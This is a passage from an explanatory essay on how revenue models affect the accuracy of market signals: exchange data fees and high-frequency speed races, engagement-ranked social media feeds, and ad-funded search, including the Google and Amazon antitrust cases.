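The two papers disagree about whether better price data encourages traders to do their own research. In Easley and colleagues' model, price data and research are more valuable together, so expensive data also discourages research, which makes prices even less accurate. Cespa and Foucault found that speculators with better price data did less research when they could choose how much to do, though pricing errors still fell as more of them bought the data. The results probably differ because the traders use the data differently. Cespa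 and Foucault's speculators post offers at stated prices, so they always know what they will pay and use past prices only as evidence about value. Easley and colleagues' traders also need the data to avoid paying too much, and research is more useful to traders who can act on it without that risk. Real traders can name a price in their orders, so Easley and colleagues' assumption that some trade without knowing the price is less realistic, as they partly concede by calling it an abstraction.

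*The Price of Exchange Data* (Foucault and Maurin, 2026) is more favorable to exchanges than the earlier paper Foucault co-wrote. It finds that when an exchange can sell data on its trades as well as access to its platform, trading fees fall, and both volume and traders' overall welfare rise. It also finds that a cap on data fees can improve the data but lower welfare.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the papers make different comparisons. Foucault and Maurin compare an exchange that sells data with one that can't, while the two earlier papers mainly compare selling data with letting everyone see it. The first two rows of Cespa and Foucault's own example match Foucault and Maurin's result. Once the exchange sells data to 6% of speculators, the access fee drops from 0.207 to 0.196 and the pricing error falls slightly.

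The models also differ in how ordinary traders respond to cost. Cespa and Foucault's liquidity traders trade the same amount whatever it costs them, so a lower fee can't create new trading. In Foucault and Maurin's model, volume can rise because some traders care about cost. A cap on data fees could then lead an exchange to raise trading fees to recover the money, which would drive those traders away. The newer paper also measures a cap's effect by everyone's gains from trading, while the older ones mainly use the accuracy of the price. A regulator who accepted all three papers would still have to decide how much accuracy is worth.

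### What happened when exchanges changed their fees

Frino, Kovačević and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test of Cespa and Foucault's prediction in *The sensitivity of trading to the cost of information*, using crude oil futures that trade in nearly identical form on two exchanges, CME and ICE. In March 2014 CME began charging new professional users $85 a month for real-time prices. Existing users paid nothing in 2014, half price in 2015 and full price from January 2016.

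After both fee increases for existing users, CME's share of price discovery fell relative to ICE's on three standard measures, meaning that new information showed up first on CME less often than before. The share had risen after March 2014, which Frino and colleagues attribute to a rush of traders signing up before the deadline to keep their free access. Automated trading on CME increased in the weeks before the deadline.

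The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of the oil price. The measure divides leadership between two exchanges, so CME's share can fall because traders moved to ICE, even if the two exchanges together price oil as accurately as before. The people who gave up their subscriptions also don't closely match the speculators in the model. A fee of $85 a month is trivial for a firm that trades oil by computer, and CME's annual report mentioned fewer screens at banks. The theory also implies that higher data fees should make trading more expensive, and Frino and colleagues found no clear sign of that.

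*Competition and Exchange Data Fees* (Brogaard and Brugler, 2020) examines three occasions when an exchange first charged for its order book data. The exchange's market share fell by about 5–8%, and informed traders were the most likely to leave. This is some evidence of competition, but the penalty for charging is small. At a hundredth of a cent per share, the exchange loses very little in trading fees, although it also loses part of its income from the tape, which depends on its share of trading.

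New data products can also attract traders to an exchange. Hendershott, Rysman and Schwabe (2024) found that when the New York Stock Exchange launched a richer data feed, both the firms that bought it and those that didn't moved more of their trading to the exchange. If subscribers were simply profiting at the other firms' expense, those firms would probably have stayed away. Hendershott and colleagues think the subscribers made the exchange a better place to trade for everyone, which is closer to Foucault and Maurin's account than to the older models.

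None of these studies compares prices with what the assets turned out to be worth, as researchers can do with a settled prediction market. But Tivnan, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Price Discovery and the Accuracy of Consolidated Data Feeds*, found that the cheaper public feed reported 60% or more of trades out of order in some heavily traded stocks, so returns calculated from it over very short periods would be wrong. Delays can be longer in a crisis. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, quotes from the New York Stock Exchange reached the public feed an average of more than ten seconds late for 1,665 securities. An investor who checks a share price once a day would notice neither problem.

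### Who decides whether data fees are fair

Many brokers can't refuse to buy the data. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires brokers that display prices to customers to use the consolidated data, and many brokers believe they also need the direct feeds to find customers the best price. In 2017, 24 companies, including Bloomberg, Citadel Securities and Vanguard, asked the SEC to make exchanges disclose what their data costs to produce.

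Exchanges and their supporters answer that trading and price data are joint products. The same computers, staff and rules produce both, so price data has no separate cost, and Oxera argues that it is efficient to recover some of the shared cost from people who use the data without trading. That is a fair reason to charge something for the data, but it doesn't show that present charges are near cost. Glosten (2020), in *Economics of the Stock Exchange Business*, doubts that competition holds down data charges as it does trading fees. The brokers' trade association, whose members buy the data, helped pay for Glosten's paper.

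In 2018, the SEC rejected one change to the fees for consolidated data and set aside fees that NYSE Arca and Nasdaq charged for their full order books, because the exchanges had not shown that the fees were reasonable. It did not find that the fees were unreasonable. A federal appeals court threw out the order-book decision in 2020 without ruling on whether the fees were fair. According to Rysman (2022), the SEC had still not settled on a benchmark by January 2022 for judging competition between exchanges that sell trading, data and colocation together.

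### The race to reach an outdated offer

Real-time data is worth most to firms that race one another. Suppose the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago. For a moment, offers to sell related shares in New York still stand at the old price. The market makers who posted those offers try to cancel them while other firms try to buy first. Everyone sees the news at almost the same time, so the winner is whoever is faster by millionths of a second. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Market makers charge for the risk by quoting wider spreads, so ordinary investors pay for it.

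Stock exchanges create the race for speed by handling messages one at a time in order of arrival. Budish and colleagues favour frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a fraction of a millisecond, process any cancellations first and then trade everything else at a single price. Being a microsecond faster would be worth almost nothing, because a market maker could cancel an outdated offer at any point in the interval. Firms chasing any outdated offer that remained would have to outbid one another, which would push the price to its new level.

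An exchange that made this change would lose income it can't easily replace. US rules let any stock trade on any exchange and steer each order to the best price, so an exchange that raises its trading fee loses trades to its rivals. But exchanges don't compete this way on speed, because a computer next to Nasdaq's is useless for a race on the New York Stock Exchange. Nasdaq once sold four grades of colocation, and the most expensive was about two microseconds faster than the cheapest and cost about ten times as much.

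Fast trading firms keep most of the winnings even so, because they can shift their own offers to a rival exchange if one charges too much for speed. With M exchanges and N fast firms, the exchanges together collect less than

M / ((M − 1)(N − 1))

of the profits from racing. For three exchanges and six firms, that is 30%.

Suppose one of the three switches to batch auctions. Its market makers no longer need to charge for the risk of being too slow, so it offers better prices, takes all the trading and can charge a fee for the improvement. Budish and colleagues show that it would earn more than (N − 1)/N, or 83%, of what the races used to be worth. But the others can copy it. Competition would then drive trading fees back to zero, nobody would pay for speed, and every exchange would be worse off than before the switch.

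Whether any exchange switches depends on how long the first to do so would have the design to itself. If the three exchanges split 30% of race profits equally, the first to switch permanently gives up 10% of those profits in return for at least 83% of them until the others catch up. At a 5% annual discount rate, the switch breaks even if copying takes about two and a half years. The true break-even time is shorter, because 10% is the most an exchange could be earning now and 83% is the least it could gain. Switching would still lose money if a rival could copy the design within a few months.

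This argument shows that the present design can survive without any agreement between exchanges, and the large ones had not adopted batch auctions when Budish and colleagues published. It doesn't prove that they held back to protect their income from selling speed. They might also have doubted that the new design would work, or disliked the cost and risk of introducing it. The theory suggests that the SEC could encourage the change without ordering every exchange to make it. It could give the first exchange to adopt batch auctions a limited period of exclusivity, and customers would move their trading there.

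### Races on the London Stock Exchange

The cost of the races was hard to measure for years because ordinary market records include only the winner. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. It counts a race when at least two participants sent orders or cancellations for the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

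The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the typical prize was about £2. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Race profits as a share of all trading volume | 0.42 basis points |
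| Race profits as a share of trading outside races | 0.53 basis points |
| Races' share of price impact | 31% |
| Estimated fall in the cost of liquidity without races | 17% |
| Annual race profits in the UK | about £60 million |

An investor who buys £10,000 of shares outside a race loses about 53 pence to the racers. That loss is about 17% of the effective spread, the gap between the price investors got and the middle of the market. The effective spread averaged just over 3 basis points, or hundredths of a per cent.

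The London figures are solid for the trading they cover, but less so when extended to other markets and later years. The share of volume in races depends on how close together two messages must be to count as a race, and it reaches 44% with the widest window, three milliseconds. The often-quoted worldwide cost of $5 billion a year is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange in 2015, and Aquilina and colleagues give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Traders and exchanges have had more than a decade since then to change their methods.

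### Half a tick for a few microseconds

These trading costs don't show that the published price is wrong. A race happens because a price is out of date, and the first firm to arrive corrects it. The average error was worth about half a tick, or half the smallest step by which a price can change. A batch auction would correct the same error at most a fraction of a millisecond later, so the two designs are indistinguishable to anyone who reads a share price as information. Polymarket's old settlement rule, by contrast, gave people a reason to push Bitcoin's price away from its value, if only for seconds.

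Like trading fees, wider spreads can still harm accuracy indirectly by making small errors unprofitable to correct. But racing adds only about half a basis point to the cost of a trade. Kalshi's taker fee on a 50-cent contract is 350 basis points of the price, several hundred times as much, and even that fee explained only a small part of Kalshi's errors.

Data fees could do more damage than speed races, because they can keep traders uninformed for longer than a few microseconds. In Cespa and Foucault's model, an exchange has a clear reason to set these fees too high, but the 39% cut in pricing error comes from made-up numbers, and the oil study measured only which exchange led the other. To measure the effect, researchers would need to find an exchange that cut its data fees sharply and compare how quickly its prices reflected company news before and after.

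## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Facebook, YouTube and X (Twitter until July 2023) charge users little or nothing and sell advertisers the space between posts. Their signal is the order of the feed, which determines what a user sees first and what the user never reaches. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that a quarter of US adults call social media their main source of news.

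### How a feed ranks posts

Feeds originally showed the newest post first. Most now use engagement ranking, in which software predicts how likely each user is to react to each post and sorts the posts by the result. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe in an audit of its ranking published in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. It combined the predictions into one number, roughly

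score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …,

where each P is the predicted chance of a reaction and each w is a weight that the company chooses.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while an insult aimed at a politician has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 point and a reply 10, the photo scores 0.30 and the insult 0.65. If a reply counts only 2, the photo scores 0.22 and the insult 0.17. The insult ranks first whenever a reply counts for more than 3 likes, and the formula takes no account of whether a post is true.

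Advertising income is the number of ads people see multiplied by the price of each. Platforms place ads between posts, so a user who scrolls further sees more ads. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) gives 2022 prices of $6.72 per thousand ad views on Facebook in the US and $1.74 on Twitter. Participants in the experiment saw roughly nine or ten ads a day on each site in a desktop browser. Each participant's ads were worth about 6 cents a day to Facebook and 2 cents to Twitter.

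### Why more reading can mean less value

People may keep reading posts they would rather not be shown, which weakens a company's argument that engagement ranking is justified because people read what they like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the bowl whether the guest wants more chips or hopes the host will move the bowl.

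In their model, a user reads posts one at a time, and two things can keep the user going. One is a considered wish to read on, which survives each post with probability q. While it lasts, each post is worth v to the user and costs W, the value of doing something else. After that, further posts are worth nothing, but the user still reads another whenever the last one was tempting enough, which happens with probability p. The average session is then

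posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and its value to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

A user who expects a negative value doesn't open the site. The table shows some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Posts read | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop reading | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
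| Harder still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Making posts better and making them more tempting both lengthen the session from 5 posts to 8, but the user benefits from better posts and is harmed by more tempting ones. A company that measures only session length can't tell the two changes apart. If it keeps making posts more tempting, the session grows to 10 posts and then drops to zero because the user quits.

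Tempting posts can also be good. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The user is then best off when p is 0.5, reading 6 posts and getting a value of 6. Reading peaks between 13 and 14 posts, where the user's value is zero. A little temptation helps the user, but the company can't tell from reading time when there is too much.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make users happy but mistakenly infers what they want from what they do. A charity or a subscription service could make the same mistake, as could a company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings. Advertising makes the mistake more costly to correct, because the company also earns money from ads shown between unwanted posts. However, the model measures a feed's value to the reader, not the accuracy of its posts.

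### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's early ranking was meant to increase clicks, likes, comments and total time on the site, according to the review article *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. In January 2018 the company announced that it would favour posts that led people to interact with one another, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after news feed changes* (2018) reported that they did. Zuckerberg also explained how interaction could bring in advertising revenue: "When you care about something, you're willing to see ads to experience it."

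In the quarter before the announcement, Facebook's daily users in the US and Canada fell for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million, while revenue and profits kept growing. Facebook therefore accepted that users would spend less time on the site in exchange for more comments and shares, which it believed would retain users for longer.

In 2021 the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents about the change, and the Wall Street Journal reported on them. Facebook's researchers had warned that the new ranking rewarded angry and sensational posts, especially about politics and news, because such posts attract comments and reshares. The Journal also reported that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes for fear of reducing engagement. The documents are better evidence of what staff believed at the time than of what the ranking did, since a critic of the company chose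 which ones to release and outsiders can't check the data behind them.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking from outside the company in February 2023, after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis plan. A browser extension collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. They saw the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

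The table shows how much Twitter's ranking changed each measure, using figures from the paper's preprint. Differences are in standard deviations of each measure in the newest-first feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
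| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter chose for them to a plain list of the newest tweets, but for political tweets they preferred the plain list. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, the feed that increased time on the site was not the one users said they preferred, which can happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

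Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person, by taking the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this tilt towards the reader's side. Both versions were exploratory, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected half the tweets available to them, so a company with millions of posts could probably do better.

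The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It also covered only one moment, so it can't show whether readers' feelings lasted. More importantly for a feed's accuracy, nobody checked whether the tweets were true, and a tweet's anger or appeal to readers doesn't show whether it is.

### What toxic posts earn

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues directly measured the link between content and income. They recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments for a randomly chosen group, without telling them. A post counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least 30% of people would find it rude or disrespectful enough to put someone off the discussion. The extension hid about 7% of what the platforms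 sent, and over six weeks the average toxicity of the remaining feed was 73% lower than the control group's.

| Change when toxic posts disappeared | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Ads per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

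Facebook lost a much larger share of its ad views than of its users' time. Users went through about a quarter fewer posts in the feed, where the ads are. The ad counts include any ads that the extension hid, so the fall in ad views comes from people scrolling less.

At 2022 prices, 2.3 fewer ads a day cost Facebook about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5.60 a year. Facebook would have to raise its ad prices by more than a third to make up for a 27% drop in views. Advertisers might pay more to avoid appearing next to abuse, though Twitter's experience suggests that their concern can be brief. Twitter's price per thousand views fell from about $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk's takeover worried advertisers, but rose to $2.23 in 2024.

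If only one platform removes toxic posts, its users also spend more time on rival platforms. People whose feeds no longer showed toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, which used up most of the time they had saved on the filtered feeds.

The evidence is strongest for Facebook. The effect on Twitter ad views was only marginally significant, and the effect on a combined index of engagement across all three platforms weakens to marginal significance under a stricter calculation of uncertainty. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, where participants said they did a little over half of their Facebook and Twitter browsing.

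A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people examined why toxic posts hold attention. Participants who saw more of them were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although this took time and earned them nothing. Participants seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts than to read neutral ones, which suggests that they disliked the posts that had held their attention. This difference did not appear for posts that were merely profane, which participants found more entertaining than clean versions.

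Toxicity is a matter of tone, and the experiment didn't measure accuracy. Facebook's largest feed experiment showed that tone and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

### The chronological feed that carried more untrustworthy posts

Before the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let an academic team alter the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking on both platforms with a newest-first feed for a random group of them from 24 September to 23 December.

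People in the newest-first group spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Judged by the reliability of its sources, Facebook's engagement-driven ranking was therefore better than the newest-first feed. A newest-first feed favours whoever posts most often and cannot push down a source that fact-checkers have repeatedly flagged.

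The change did not measurably affect political polarisation, knowledge of the election and the news, or turnout. Two other experiments in the same project also left attitudes unchanged. One removed reshared posts, which cut both political news and content from untrustworthy sources. The other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

Three months may be too short to change opinions that people have formed over years, and Facebook is only one of their sources. The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, gave both explanations in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* (2023) and said they didn't know which was right. Other people in a participant's network also kept the usual ranking, which still influenced what they shared. Still, these results are good evidence that switching off engagement ranking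 would not quickly make people better informed or less divided.

Meta could not block the studies' findings, and the academics had the final say over the writing. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) question the ranking that Guess and colleagues used as their comparison. They point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, some of them to push down untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020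 to 8 March 2021.

Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed, or equivalently 69% higher in the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, then by a rough calculation the ranked feed's share without them would have been 0.591/0.76, or 78%, of the newest-first feed's. The newest-first feed's share would still have been about 29% higher.

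That suggests the result holds in direction but is less than half as large. The estimate could be too low or too high. The changes probably covered only the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, which would make 29% too low. But the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and election falsehoods may have surged in November, in which case the changes reduced the untrustworthy share by more than 24%. The ranked feed's advantage would vanish only if the changes had cut that share by 41% over the whole experiment.

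The dispute also affects how to interpret the experiment. In late 2020, Facebook's ranking combined predicted engagement with deliberate demotion of unreliable sources, and it demoted them more than usual. Its advantage over a newest-first feed is therefore weak evidence of how a feed ranked by engagement alone would perform.

### Switching the ranking on

Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar test on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. They paid 4,965 US users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked "For you" feed or the newest-first "Following" feed. Some participants had to switch feeds, and others stayed on the one they already used.

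People who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one used X more, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect from switching the ranking off, which matches the result on Facebook. Neither switch affected party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

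Their explanation is that people who saw the ranked feed began following conservative activists it had shown them. Those who later left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so the ranking continued to affect what they saw. If so, the 2020 experiments could not have detected the influence of a ranking that participants had already used for years. But the people who switched the ranking on came from the roughly 1,200 participants (24%) who had chosen the newest-first feed themselves, and they may differ from other users in ways the surveys didn't record.

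The content of the two feeds is more relevant to accuracy than the shift in opinion. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the newest-first feed and 11% of the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. Gauthier and colleagues didn't check whether individual posts were accurate, and a newspaper's post isn't always more accurate than an activist's. Even so, a reader who wants to know what happened is probably worse off with fewer news reports and more posts from activists. X has a commercial reason to prefer posts that keep people on the site over links to a newspaper, but the study doesn't show whether that caused the difference.

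Ranking can also change what people write. Users in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment wrote less toxic posts when they saw fewer toxic ones, and Milli and colleagues expect authors to produce more of whatever a ranking rewards. X strengthened that reward in July 2023, when it began paying creators a share of advertising revenue, at first for ads in the replies to their posts. In late 2024 it switched to paying for engagement from its subscribers. Under either scheme, a creator earns more from a post that starts an argument, whether or not the post is accurate.

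The effect of the payments on what people post is harder to determine. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment compared feeds and began in the same month as the payments, so it can't isolate the effect of pay. X pays only accounts above a certain audience size, so a better test would compare the accuracy of posts from accounts just above and just below that threshold.

### Better rankings and what they cost

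Feeds can also be ranked by criteria other than engagement or recency. In 2025 another independent team used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that this changed how people felt about the other party, unlike the changes in the 2020 experiments.

Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 US users of Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, around the 2024 election. The researchers gave each person an engagement-ranked feed, a newest-first feed, or one that ranked toxic posts and posts from the most prolific accounts lower. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. That is encouraging for users, but a company that sells advertising would also want to know whether it changed how much people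 scrolled.

A better ranking may sometimes cost a platform little revenue. When the 2020 project reduced posts from like-minded sources, people saw less misinformation and spent about as much time on Facebook as before. Companies also have reasons to ask users what they want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that this can make people more likely to keep coming back. Rankings still rely mainly on engagement, partly because companies collect far more clicks than survey answers.

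Charging readers directly would weaken the link between how much they scroll and how much a platform earns, but it might not bring in enough money. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) argues that platforms rely on advertising partly because people are more sensitive to being charged money than to seeing more ads.

Facebook's emergency changes come closest to showing that income made a feed less reliable. They lowered the share of untrustworthy news while the site kept running, so a more accurate design was available. Facebook later withdrew them, and Bagchi and colleagues cite reporting in which some employees said the company did so for growth. The evidence for this motive comes from staff accounts, and Facebook has not published how much the changes reduced engagement.

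## Search engines paid by advertisers

In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998), then doctoral students at Stanford, described their new search engine, Google. In an appendix, they wrote that they expected any search engine funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which a search engine selling ads to phone companies would struggle to justify to them. Brin and Page wanted at least one good search engine to remain in the academic world.

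Google began selling ads in 2000. *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Kinni, 2024) reports that by 2024 search ads were the largest form of advertising in the world, with expected revenue of more than $300 billion that year. The signal is the results page, which mixes unpaid results, ordered by the engine's estimate of their relevance, with ads, whose sponsors usually pay for each click.

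### How ads can make a results page worse

Ads can displace better results. Search engines sell ad slots by auction and score each ad roughly by multiplying the bid by the chance of a click. Suppose a shop that closely matches a search bids $1 per click, and the engine expects 8% of searchers to click its ad. A shop that matches less closely bids $5, and the engine expects 2% to click. The first ad is worth 8 cents each time it appears and the second 10 cents, so the poorer match goes on top. The operator also sets the minimum score an ad needs to appear in the main column. Lowering that minimum brings in more ads and pushes the unpaid results further down the page.

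Displacement does less harm if searchers recognise the ads and skip them, but some don't. In *Advertising Disclosures*, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) labelled search ads "Paid Advertisements" for a random group of users, who clicked 25% fewer ads than users who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". Some users had presumably taken the ads for ordinary results, although the blunter label may also have put off people who already knew they were ads.

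Advertising can also weaken the operator's reason to improve the unpaid results. Brin and Page noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that search. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people search for the airline and each ad click costs the airline $1. The ad might earn the search engine $50 when the homepage is the first unpaid result and $600 when it is missing. The homepage can stay missing without anyone hiding it on purpose, because fixing the problem would lose money and the engineers have other things to do.

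An ad that appears when someone searches for the advertiser's own name gives the searcher no new information. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that when eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its name, unpaid results picked up 99.5% of the clicks the ads had been getting.

Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2012 that a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had shown some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. Microsoft therefore gave weight to sessions per user when it judged experiments. A session is a run of searches that ends after a 30-minute break, so retrying a failed search adds to the search count but not to the session count. Worse results can raise revenue at first, and the operator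 loses money only if people stop coming back.

### What Google's own study found

An antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought in 2020 raised the question of whether people would stop coming back to Google. On 5 August 2024, a federal court in Washington held that Google had illegally monopolised two markets, general search and the text ads that appear with it, through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers (Congressional Research Service, *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*, 2024). Google handled about 90% of US searches in 2020 and almost 95% of those on phones.

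One piece of evidence was a 2020 Google study of how making its search results significantly worse would affect its search revenue. According to Judge Amit Mehta's opinion, the study showed that Google would not lose revenue. Mehta compared this to the power to raise prices. A company with strong competitors can't make its product much worse without losing customers, so the ability to do so is evidence of a monopoly.

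The study shows what Google could have done. The court did not find that Google deliberately made its results worse, and it described Google as the industry's highest-quality search engine. The study's result, as the court states it, is about revenue, but the judge used it to draw an inference about users. The Bing bug shows that revenue and users can move in opposite directions, so revenue could hold steady because nobody left or because those who stayed clicked on more ads. Either way, Google's income gave it little reason to protect quality. It had other reasons, such as its reputation and the fear of a future rival, but they are harder to measure.

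Emails that became evidence in the case show Google's managers arguing about a similar problem. In early 2019 the number of searches was growing more slowly than Google had planned, and managers from the search and advertising teams worked together to increase it. Ben Gomes, who then ran search, objected to using the number of searches as a target. He pointed out that Google could easily increase it in ways that were bad for users, such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. He also worried that his team was becoming too involved with ads and that this was bad for the product.

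The emails are good evidence that a senior manager saw the conflict, but they don't show that Google took any of the steps he listed and argued against. Google has said that its advertising systems do not affect its unpaid results. This covers the order of the unpaid results, but not how many ads appear above them or how much Google spends on improving them.

The judge also found that Google had harmed advertisers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of court slides, quotes his findings that Google charged more for text ads than a competitive market would have allowed and made them worse for the companies that bought them. Advertisers received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad on searches similar to the phrase the advertiser chose. That could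 harm searchers too, since they may see ads from companies that would not have picked their searches.

### The remedy and the appeals

In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered remedies meant to help rivals compete. They last six years and cover some of Google's generative AI products as well as search, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts, and it must share some of its data with competitors and supply them with search results and ads. It kept its Chrome browser, which the government had wanted it to sell, and it may still pay Apple to offer Google on the iPhone. The order does not limit how many ads Google shows or where it puts them, so any improvement to the results page would come from giving dissatisfied users better alternatives.

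The order took effect on 3 February 2026, but its most important part, data sharing, was slow to start. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to provide any data. The committee overseeing the remedy had not set licence terms or privacy safeguards, or decided which companies counted as competitors.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The second reason raises a concern about the quality of the results, because Apple chooses the default search engine for iPhone users and also receives a share of the income from ads on searches made through its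 browser, so it gains when they click on more ads.

The government wants a ban on such payments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, argues that the judge rejected a ban without deciding whether competition could recover without one. The appeals court had not yet scheduled a hearing then. The two sides later asked for one as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

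### The allegation against Amazon

Sellers pay Amazon for places in its product search results. In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. They alleged, among other things, that Amazon replaced relevant results with ads and knowingly accepted more ads that had little to do with the search. According to the complaint, Amazon staff called such ads "defects", and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because the extra advertising was so profitable.

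No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. Amazon denies breaking the law. When the FTC filed the suit, Amazon called it wrong on the facts and the law and said it would lead to higher prices and slower deliveries. A judge in Seattle is due to try the case without a jury from 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*), though the two sides have disputed in court filings whether that date should move.

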